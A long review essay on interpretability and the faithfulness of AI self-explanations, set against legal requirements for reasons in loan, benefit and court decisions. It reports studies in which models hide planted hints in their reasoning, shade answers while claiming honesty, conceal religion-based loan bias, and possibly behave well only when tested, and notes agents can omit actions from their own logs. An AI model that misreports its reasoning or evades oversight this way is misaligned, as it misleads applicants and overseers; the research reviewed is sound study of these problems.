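In *Interpretability as Alignment*, Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) argue that auditors, certifiers and insurers should base their judgments on causal evidence from inside models. Training and testing a model on its outputs can leave its internal reasoning unexamined, so the model might behave well while pursuing an aim nobody intended. Post-hoc methods such as SHAP can be manipulated, whereas an intervention on a circuit is an experiment that an outsider with access to the model can repeat. They want developers to design models with separable components and permanent logs that let an auditor trace an output to the circuits behind it.

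Sengupta and colleagues are right about what an auditor would want. But their argument depends on reproducible evidence, and Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 small often contradicted each other. Sengupta and colleagues concede that current tools don't scale to frontier models, cite the work on non-unique explanations, and warn of "explanation theater", meaning persuasive stories that collapse under scrutiny. Their proposal to start with trial audits of medium-sized open models is sensible. Models built for inspection might also give more stable results than GPT-2 small, which wasn't built for it.

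Whether a traced mechanism is needed as evidence depends on the claim. To test whether a CV gap lowers scores, an auditor can remove the gap from a few hundred applications and run the model again, without finding any circuit. Hidden objectives are harder to test for, because a model may behave well whenever it recognizes a test. *Position*, a May 2026 paper on the limits of behavioral testing, argues that such tests cannot establish the absence of hidden objectives and that mechanistic interpretability is not yet mature enough to fill the gap. If that is correct, no expert can currently certify by either method that a frontier model has no hidden objectives.

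An expert could limit her testimony to the claim that suppressing one feature raised the applicant's score. She would not have to defend a complete circuit, and the other side's expert could repeat the experiment if given access to the model's weights. The experts could still disagree about what the feature represents and how strongly to suppress it.

### What would change the assessment

Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m, which has a different architecture, but had not run the replication when the paper appeared. The replication could show whether the instability is peculiar to GPT-2 small, but it would provide little evidence about frontier models, which are much larger.

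A more decisive study would give several independent teams the same frontier model and a random sample of its real decisions. Each team would choose its own defensible methods and answer a legally relevant question, such as whether a gap in an applicant's CV lowered the score. If at least 80% of the analyses, and preferably 95%, agreed on most decisions, circuit evidence would pass the test it failed on GPT-2 small. The teams would have to report the decisions they could not explain, since Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts.

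The teams could all agree and still be wrong, so the study would also need models with a known mechanism. Suppose the organizers trained 100 hiring models and secretly made 50 of them penalize CV gaps. If the teams caught 45 of the 50 and wrongly flagged 2 of the others, their miss rate would be 10% and their false alarm rate 4%. A judge could use those error rates to weigh a circuit explanation, as with any other forensic method. If the teams did no better than auditors who removed the gap from a CV and ran the model again, a court deciding whether a model penalizes gaps would have little reason to hear about circuits.

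## Language models that state their own reasons

An official who cannot trace a language model's internal computation can still ask it why it refused an application. The reply takes almost no effort to get, is in plain language and concerns the individual case. It therefore closely resembles the explanations the law requires, such as the "clear and meaningful" explanation in the AI Act or the specific reasons in an American credit notice. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that users often find models' self-explanations convincing. Many researchers also rely on models' written reasoning. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used such reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model.

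The law also requires the explanation to be true. An American lender must describe the factors it actually considered, and a European lender must describe the procedure it actually applied. Researchers call the corresponding property faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output.

### Reasoning before the answer and explanations after it

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model chooses each token based on all the text so far, so this reasoning can influence the answer. If a model has just written that a family's income is 2,400 euros and the limit is 2,000, it will probably refuse the benefit. But the prompt can also lead to the answer without going through the written reasoning, as *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites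 research in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

If someone asks a model to explain an answer it has already given, the explanation cannot have influenced that answer. It may still be accurate, but it is a reconstruction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) reports that the same model can also give different answers and different explanations when run again on the same input. A bank that asks twice may therefore get different explanations for the same refusal.

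### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Haiku uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits and a memorized table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the graph for the answer in this conversation showed the same two routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch between explanation and computation arises because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add separately.

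Haiku's explanation is correct arithmetic, and anyone can use it to confirm that the answer is 95, but it misdescribes how Haiku got that answer. An engineer who relied on it to investigate why Haiku got some other sum wrong might waste days looking for a faulty carrying step.

Written reasoning can also be accurate. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the intermediate step that Claude wrote out. Claude also wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, but the researchers found no evidence that it had. Their method misses a lot, so this is weaker evidence than the addition example. Given a hint about the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards and made up steps that led to it. A reader who saw only the text could easily have believed all of these accounts.

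### Tests with planted hints

Researchers can test faithfulness on a larger scale if they know what influenced an answer. Turpin and colleagues gave the first well-known demonstration in 2023 by adding misleading cues to prompts. For example, they attributed an answer to an authority or arranged the sample questions so that the position of the right answer followed a pattern. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their reasoning (Young 2026, *Lie to Me*).

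In 2025 Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They put six types of hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Models were least likely to acknowledge a claim that they had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%) and most likely to acknowledge that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key (79.4%).

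These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the two studies. Even on the same transcripts, one automated method put the average for all 12 models at 69.7% and another at 82.6%. A vendor's claim that its model's reasoning is "90% faithful" would therefore mean little without a description of the test.

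Young also searched the texts for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though the final answers may lack the keywords only because they leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant normally receives the final text, so a company could have a fairly accurate account in its logs and still send her a letter that omits the decisive factor.

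### Influences that nobody planted

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) consider hint tests less informative for recent models, which often ignore the hints. They instead tested whether a model's own preferences affect its answers. In one task, a user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total, and adds that a good or a bad cause will receive a donation depending on whether the estimate exceeds a threshold.

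In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and then 36 million, while repeatedly saying it was giving an honest answer. Some other models, especially Qwen's, wrote openly that they were aiming for the good cause. Betley and colleagues caution that many of the biases they found are small and that they developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models.

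Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested decisions much closer to those the law covers. They had seven models act as loan officers on 2,500 invented applications, and changed one attribute at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the rejection, and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the approval.

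Across all the applications, Claude approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the applicant's religion reversed the decision, Claude's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of responses. The other models showed different biases. Five of the seven favored women in loan decisions by roughly two to three percentage points without saying so. Another model wrote the variations, so some may have changed more than the intended attribute, although the researchers filtered out many of those.

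### When stated reasoning is informative

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that hint tests are too strict. A written narrative cannot include everything that happens in a network, so leaving out a hint does not by itself make the reasoning unfaithful. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* similarly treats the reasoning as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks, rather than as a report on its thinking. An engineer can learn a lot from an incomplete scratchpad, but a credit notice has to list the principal reasons, so it is defective if it omits the fact that reversed the decision.

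A model's stated reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared two kinds of hints on eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Simple hints gave a wrong answer outright, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to compute it. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 gave the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint 38 percentage points more often than it gave that answer with no hint. With complex hints, the difference fell to 5 points. Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but it almost always disclosed doing so.

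Dhoot and colleagues tested each model on only 60 questions, and could not tell whether the models were unable to work out complex hints silently or just less inclined to follow them. Their result is still encouraging for complicated work, such as calculating a pension from forty years of contributions. It is less reassuring about discrimination, because a model can react to a name or a religion without writing out any calculation.

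Explanations given after the fact are also useful, though limited, evidence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had models predict how another model would answer related questions. Seeing the other model's explanation corrected about a third of the wrong predictions for the best models.

### A refusal letter written by a model

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans and write the decision letters. An applicant reads that her debt payments are too high relative to her income. The reason is specific, she can confirm the figures, and a lawyer would find nothing wrong with the wording. But if the model would have approved her with the same figures and a different religion, the letter leaves out that her religion affected the decision, and the bank may not know that it did.

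As with the gap in a CV, the bank could find out by changing the application and running the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. To test whether the names "max" and "min" were causing the error, the investigating model replaced them with "a" and "b", and the error occurred in only 1 of 30 attempts. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars. Three tools that read a model's internal activity did not help predict which changes would affect its answer.

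Thirty runs can reveal a strong influence on one application, but not an average bias of 3.7 points. That takes thousands of applications.

A safer arrangement is to let another system make the decision and use the language model only to put the reasons into words. In an example from *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received SHAP scores for a refused loan and wrote a friendly letter naming the 48-month repayment period as the main factor. The letter matched the size, direction and order of the scores, but it can't be a better explanation than the scores themselves.

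A true reason for a decision may be useless even when explicit rules determine the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that American public housing rules exclude for two reasons, because it has assets above $100,000 and because it owns a suitable home. A Gemma model mentioned only the assets. If the family spends the money and reapplies, the agency will refuse it again because of the home.

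Common tests of faithfulness give conflicting results for such a letter. The stated reason passes a test of whether it is enough by itself to produce the refusal, but fails a test of whether removing it changes the result. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that tests of these two kinds can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice between them needs to be justified by the setting. The second test is more relevant to a family that wants to reapply.

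Arunkumar V tested 20 models on applications refused for several independent reasons. The five strongest models cited enough of the reasons for the applicant to reverse the decision in 92% to 99% of cases, while the smaller open models did so in 23% to 70%. When a refusal had four or more reasons, even the strongest averaged only 84%. Arunkumar V recommends generating the explanation from the decision rules themselves. An agency that already has software to apply its rules can have that software list every rule the applicant failed, and leave only the wording to the model.

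### Records of what an agent did

A growing number of systems are agents, which search databases, call other software and take actions over many steps. An organisation can record what an agent does instead of relying on the model's account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs, outcomes and written reasoning, and that the organisations using the agent protect the logs against tampering.

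Suppose an AI agent at a benefits office looks up a woman's income, proposes to stop her payments, gets a caseworker's approval and sends her a letter giving reasons. A complete record of these steps could be more useful to her than the reasons in the letter. It might show that the agent retrieved the income of someone with the same name, or that the caseworker approved the proposal four seconds after it appeared.

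| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Which data the agent received | Which of them affected the result |
| Tool calls | What it looked up and what came back | Lookups that bypassed the log |
| Approvals | Who approved the proposal, and when | Whether that person examined the case |
| Written reasoning | What the model wrote | Whether this determined the result |
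| Outcome | What the office did | Why |

How much a record can establish depends on its design. *Brain API* (2026) lists six questions an auditor might ask about a decision. An auditor could answer two from an ordinary log with one proposal and one verdict, and all six from a fuller record, including whether someone could derive the decision again. The developers chose the questions and evaluated their own system, so the comparison illustrates what a log can lack more than it proves the system's worth.

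*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proposes a log that nobody can edit, in which a supervising program records every agent proposal it rejects and the rule it would have broken. If that program applies fixed rules, the entry shows the actual reason for the rejection. The entry doesn't show why the agent made the proposal.

It is also hard to prove from a log that something did not happen. If the agent at the benefits office searched the woman's social media and left this out of its log, the log would be identical to that of an agent that never made the search, so no one could tell the two apart by reading it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves a general version of this point and adds that agents often record their own approvals. The remedy is a record that the audited organisation cannot alter, such as the log of a gateway through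 which every search must pass. If the gateway log showed no search of the woman's social media, that would be good evidence that the agent made none.

An auditor with complete inputs and the exact version of the model could also repeat the decision with one fact changed, but someone has to do this work. Britain's Home Office uses generative AI to summarise cases and search country information for asylum decisions. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reported in October 2026 after a six-month investigation that the Home Office does not tell claimants about the tools, and that its experts had checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

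## Legal reasons compared with causes

Laws and researchers use the word "explanation" both for what caused a decision and for what justifies it. If a bank can prove which facts led its model to refuse an applicant, she may still ask why those facts entitled the bank to refuse her, and testing the model cannot show that. The bank might also have a good ground for refusing her that had no effect on the model's output.

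### What produced a decision and what permits it

A causal account describes what produced an output. Roughly, it is correct if changing the stated cause would have changed the output in the predicted way. It can be correct even if the cause was not a fair or lawful basis for the decision.

A legal reason consists of facts and a rule that permits the decision given those facts. For example, a bank might tell a loan applicant, "Your debts exceed half your yearly income, and we do not lend above that limit." The applicant can dispute the facts, deny that the rule covers her, or argue that the bank is not allowed to have such a rule.

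Philosophers similarly distinguish normative reasons from motivating reasons, and *How should an explanation be?* (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, 2025) applies this distinction to EU law on AI. A normative reason counts in favour of an action and can make it right, while a motivating reason is the one a person acts on. A landlord may have a normative reason to turn down a tenant who left her last home owing rent, yet turn her down because he dislikes her accent. Philosophers of science likewise separate how someone reached a conclusion (the context of discovery) from how they defend it (the context of justification). The chemist August Kekulé said that a daydream about a snake biting its tail gave him the ring structure of benzene, but chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence.

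People who receive automated decisions want to know both how the outcome came about and why it was warranted, according to *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025). They tend to see the software as a "hand puppet" of the institution behind it, so they expect the institution to defend the result.

Giving a reason also commits the person who gives it, as the legal scholar Frederick Schauer explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he will carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason has to follow it in later cases or point to a relevant difference. Schauer compares this to making a promise.

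In 1948, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that when a court enforces a racist restriction in a property deed, the state itself is discriminating. The Court later declined to apply that reasoning to every will, contract and trespass case, which suggests to Schauer that the Court never took it very seriously.

A feature score creates no such commitment. In the earlier example of a bank that looks only at income and debt, high debt had a Shapley value of −20 for the applicant with a low income. For an applicant with the same debt and a normal income, the value would be −10. Both values are correct, but the next applicant can't use either to work out how the bank will treat her debt.

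Public authorities have to give reasons partly so that courts can review what they do. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article binds the EU's own institutions and agencies, so someone who is refused a loan by a private bank cannot use it and has to rely on the GDPR and consumer credit law.

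Under EU case law, an institution must give reasons clear enough for the person affected to understand the grounds for its decision and for a court to review them. It must normally give these reasons with the decision. The courts consider whether an institution gave adequate reasons separately from whether those reasons were right, so an institution can lose for failing to give adequate reasons even if its decision was otherwise sound.

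### One refusal, with a true cause and a false reason

The combination of low income and high debt caused the refusal by bringing the applicant's score below the pass mark. The bank could justify the refusal with a rule against lending to people whose income leaves too little to cover their existing debts. If the bank really has such a rule and can support it, the cause and the legal reason match.

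Suppose a second bank, whose model gives no weight to debt, refuses her because of her postcode. Many immigrants live in her district, and the postcode acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. An engineer could truthfully report that the postcode lowered her score by 30 points. This identifies the cause but gives no lawful ground for the refusal.

Suppose the bank writes in its letter instead that her debts are too high for her income. The figures are right, the law allows a bank to refuse a loan for that reason, and this bank has a written policy of doing so. But its model would have rejected her application even if she had owed nothing.

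An investigator could expose a false reason in the letter by checking whether the bank applied it to other applicants. If debt was the reason, the bank should also have refused other people with the same income and debt. If the records show that it approved fifty such applicants in other districts, the bank has to identify a relevant difference or withdraw the reason. The investigator needs the bank's past decisions, but not access to the model.

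| Error | What a causal account can reveal | What asking for a legal reason can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination through a proxy | That the postcode changed the result | Whether the bank has a lawful ground for using postcodes |
| A wrong fact | Whether the correct figure would have changed the result | Which fact the bank relies on, so that she can dispute it |
| A rule nobody adopted | That the model follows a certain pattern | That nobody at the bank can defend the pattern as a rule |

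Discrimination cases often need both kinds of evidence. Under EU equality law, a criterion that looks neutral but disadvantages an ethnic group can still be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The claimant would begin with evidence of the postcode's effect, and the outcome would then depend on whether the bank could justify using it.

The first bank's model, for example, uses a rule that nobody at the bank chose. It learned during training to make an extra deduction for applicants with both a low income and high debt. The rule may be well founded, but the bank has little reason to check until somebody asks it to defend the rule.

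### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas argued in 2018 that a model can be hard to assess in two ways. It may be inscrutable, meaning nobody can work out its rules, or nonintuitive, meaning people know the rules but cannot see why they make sense. An applicant can read a scorecard that deducts points for having a checking account but still cannot tell whether the deduction is reasonable.

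Selbst and Barocas argued that explanations help people judge a decision mainly because people combine them with intuitions about what ought to matter. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns nobody would have guessed, and intuition is of little use for judging those. They therefore wanted developers to document the reasons for a model's design, including their choice of data and goals.

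An example from Freiesleben and colleagues supports the claim that knowing the rule is not enough. A bank refuses a 17-year-old and approves a nearly identical applicant who is 18. The counterfactual "you would have been approved if you were a year older" looks arbitrary to someone who does not know that only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to take out a loan. Someone relying on intuition alone would mistake this lawful decision for an error. Intuition can also lead people to accept a rule that sounds sensible but has no evidence behind it. Documentation would help in both cases, if the developers had good reasons to record.

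Writing for a Harvard working group in 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Mason Kortz started from what courts need and proposed that an explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors in a decision were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases had different outcomes. A company can often answer these questions by testing a system from outside. They also recommended that the law should for now require roughly the same explanations from AI as from people.

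Their list works well in a courtroom because the judge already knows the law. If the evidence shows that a postcode changed the result, the judge can work out whether that was legal. An applicant who reads the same evidence in a letter may not know which factors the law forbids or what justification the bank would have to give.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on people's interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to look after their own interests when an institution has power over them. They need to plan ahead, for example by working out how to get a loan, and to hold the institution responsible when it treats them wrongly. A counterfactual is often enough for planning. To hold a bank responsible, they also need to know what rule it claims to follow and why it thinks the rule is acceptable. Vredenburgh's account therefore calls for explanations that give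 both causes and justifications.

Freiesleben and colleagues complain that Vredenburgh and other scholars who expect explanations to help people contest decisions are often vague about how this would work. Huang and Grote set a more definite standard: a decision is contestable if the person has information that gives her a basis for demanding that the bank revoke it. That information need not be an explanation. It could be evidence that the model was very uncertain about her. By this standard, "we recorded your income as 1,400 euros" may be more useful to her than a Shapley value, because she can prove that the figure is wrong.

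### Górski's case for justifiable AI

Górski calls technical explanations a regulatory fiction and argues for "justifiable AI" instead, based on a comparison with judges. A judgment sets out the facts, the law and the argument that connects them, and nobody expects the judge to disclose the brain activity or stray thoughts that occurred during deliberation. Górski thinks a bank should give a refused borrower much the same kind of justification, including the relevant terms of any contract, and that the bank's supervisors should be able to examine it too.

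Górski also compares a credit score to the testimony of an expert witness. A Polish court may follow an expert's opinion and usually does, but it cannot justify a judgment merely by noting that the expert reached that conclusion. A bank that buys a score should likewise have to explain why it relied on the score in the particular case. Under European data protection guidelines, companies should similarly explain why the categories of data they use are pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision.

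The comparison with neurons is a good argument against sending applicants a list of weights, but it is less convincing against counterfactuals. When a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan at another address, it answers a question much like whether a judge would have given a white defendant the same sentence. Lawyers ask such questions about causes because discrimination law often depends on what made the difference.

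Górski suggests that a language model could draft the justifications from the case file and the output of technical explanation methods. Because such a draft could sound convincing and still be false, Górski would add a layer of logical rules that express expert knowledge of how the scoring system works.

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) favours systems that set out arguments for and against a result. One way to do this is to represent a past case as three rules, one for each side and a third that settles which of them prevails. In a loan decision, the first rule might count high debt against the applicant, the second might count ten years without a missed payment in her favour, and the third might let the first prevail if repayments would take more than 40% of her income. She could then challenge any of the three rules.

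A drawback is that somebody has to write all these rules. Freiesleben and colleagues make this objection to an earlier tool by Henin and Le Métayer, which generates evidence for and against a decision. The tool requires a complete logical specification of the organisation's norms and a ranking of the arguments by strength. A bank that had written its lending rules this precisely could use them to make the decisions. The stated reason would then also be the cause, and the bank would not need a separate system to justify a neural network's decisions.

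### Justification without a causal check

If the law required only a sound justification, a bank could usually find one after its model had refused someone. Suppose a credit file contains 20 facts, and each has an independent 10% chance of providing an acceptable ground for refusal. At least one fact would provide a ground in about 88% of cases (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the bank could then write a lawful-sounding letter whatever had actually caused the refusal.

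Similarly, Górski notes that American courts tolerated the secrecy of the COMPAS tool where the decision had a separate rationale. In the leading case, *State v. Loomis* (2016), the judge had referred to the COMPAS score when sentencing the defendant, but later said that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. The judge may well have been right, but nobody could test this by rerunning the sentencing without the score.

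An auditor could check a bank's reasons for refusing an applicant by rerunning the bank's model. If the refusal letter had to state every ground, the auditor could change all of those facts at once. If the model still refused the applicant, the letter would have left something out. Changing the facts one at a time would not work if two grounds were each enough for a refusal. The auditor should also change facts that the letter does not mention, such as the postcode, because an unlawful factor may have contributed to the result alongside a lawful one.

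This procedure works equally well whether the letter came from a clerk, a template or a language model. It supplements the justification but cannot replace it, because the auditor can confirm that debt caused the refusal without knowing whether the bank's limit on debt is reasonable.

### Human deciders and the double standard

People also misreport the causes of their decisions. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

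The reasons judges give may not be what led them to their decisions. The Legal Realists, an American school of thought, held that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. Schauer concludes that many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid about how the judge reached the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) makes the same point about officials. Even if the law requires their written reasons to reflect their true reasoning, the requirement has limited effect because it is so difficult to see how an official actually reasoned.

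John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of AI apply a double standard. People accept explanations from each other in terms of beliefs and goals, without asking how the brain works. Zerilli and colleagues think people should expect similar explanations from machines, and not demand an account of a model's internal architecture.

They have a good case against requiring a full account of the mechanism behind every refusal. But there are reasons to ask more of a model than of a loan officer in other respects. One is that having to give reasons can change what a person decides. Judges say a judgment "will not write" when they have reached a conclusion but find they cannot justify it, and they can then change the outcome. A scoring model produces its result whether or not anyone can justify it, unless the bank adds a step that blocks refusals without a justification.

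A model can also repeat one mistake across every branch of a bank, whereas a prejudiced loan officer affects only the applications that officer handles. Models are also much easier to test. An auditor can submit the same application to a model a thousand times with different postcodes, but a loan officer would remember the first one. It seems fair to require this test of models because it is easy to run, even though it can't be used on people.

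The comparison with humans can also favour AI. If a model replaces officials whose true reasons nobody could discover, and the agency tests it regularly, applicants may be better protected than before. Without the tests, explanations of the model's decisions would be as unverifiable as the officials' explanations were.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

An explanation can affect whether people challenge a decision even if it gives them no means of judging it. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of November 2026, gives the average answers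 on seven-point scales:

| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked) or 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The explanations worked mainly by making people feel the process was fair. Feeling respected was the strongest factor, and accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. The groups that got an explanation still leaned towards appealing, with averages above the scale's midpoint of 4. The participants were imagining a case, and people who have lost a real one may behave differently.

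A court could reasonably see this as a success. Prajescu and Confalonieri expect that people who understand the reason for a decision against them will be able to accept it. Fewer hopeless appeals would save everyone time and money, and respect matters in its own right. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* argues that letting people contest a ruling is valuable both because it corrects errors and because it respects their dignity.

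The explanations in Dublin seem to have served people's dignity, but they may have made errors less likely to be corrected. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings, of which 100 are wrong, and 60% of the losing parties appeal. If explanations cut this to 45% for right and wrong rulings alike, there are 135 fewer appeals against correct rulings, but the number of wrong rulings that nobody appeals rises from 40 to 55. The explanations would do more good if they discouraged appeals only against correct rulings, but the reported results do not show whether they did.

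Another experiment suggests that they might not. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. They showed its predictions to 83 people with varying amounts of accurate but largely irrelevant information, such as the model's 93.7% accuracy. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

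Participants who saw the most information agreed with the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others, and they trusted it more than those who saw the least. They were also less likely to report problems with race or gender. No participant fully worked out how the model made its predictions. Correll and colleagues chose an extreme model and deliberately left out the figures that would have exposed it, but a company that writes its own explanations could do the same.

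People who trust an AI system more may also check its claims less. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found that people who trusted the system more were more likely to follow its advice, while those who trusted it less relied more on the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This correlation does not prove that raising someone's trust makes them check less.

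The Dublin researchers could test which reading is right by giving some participants a ruling that contains a mistake, such as a wrong date or someone else's criminal record. If the explanation helps people protect themselves, those participants should become more likely to appeal.
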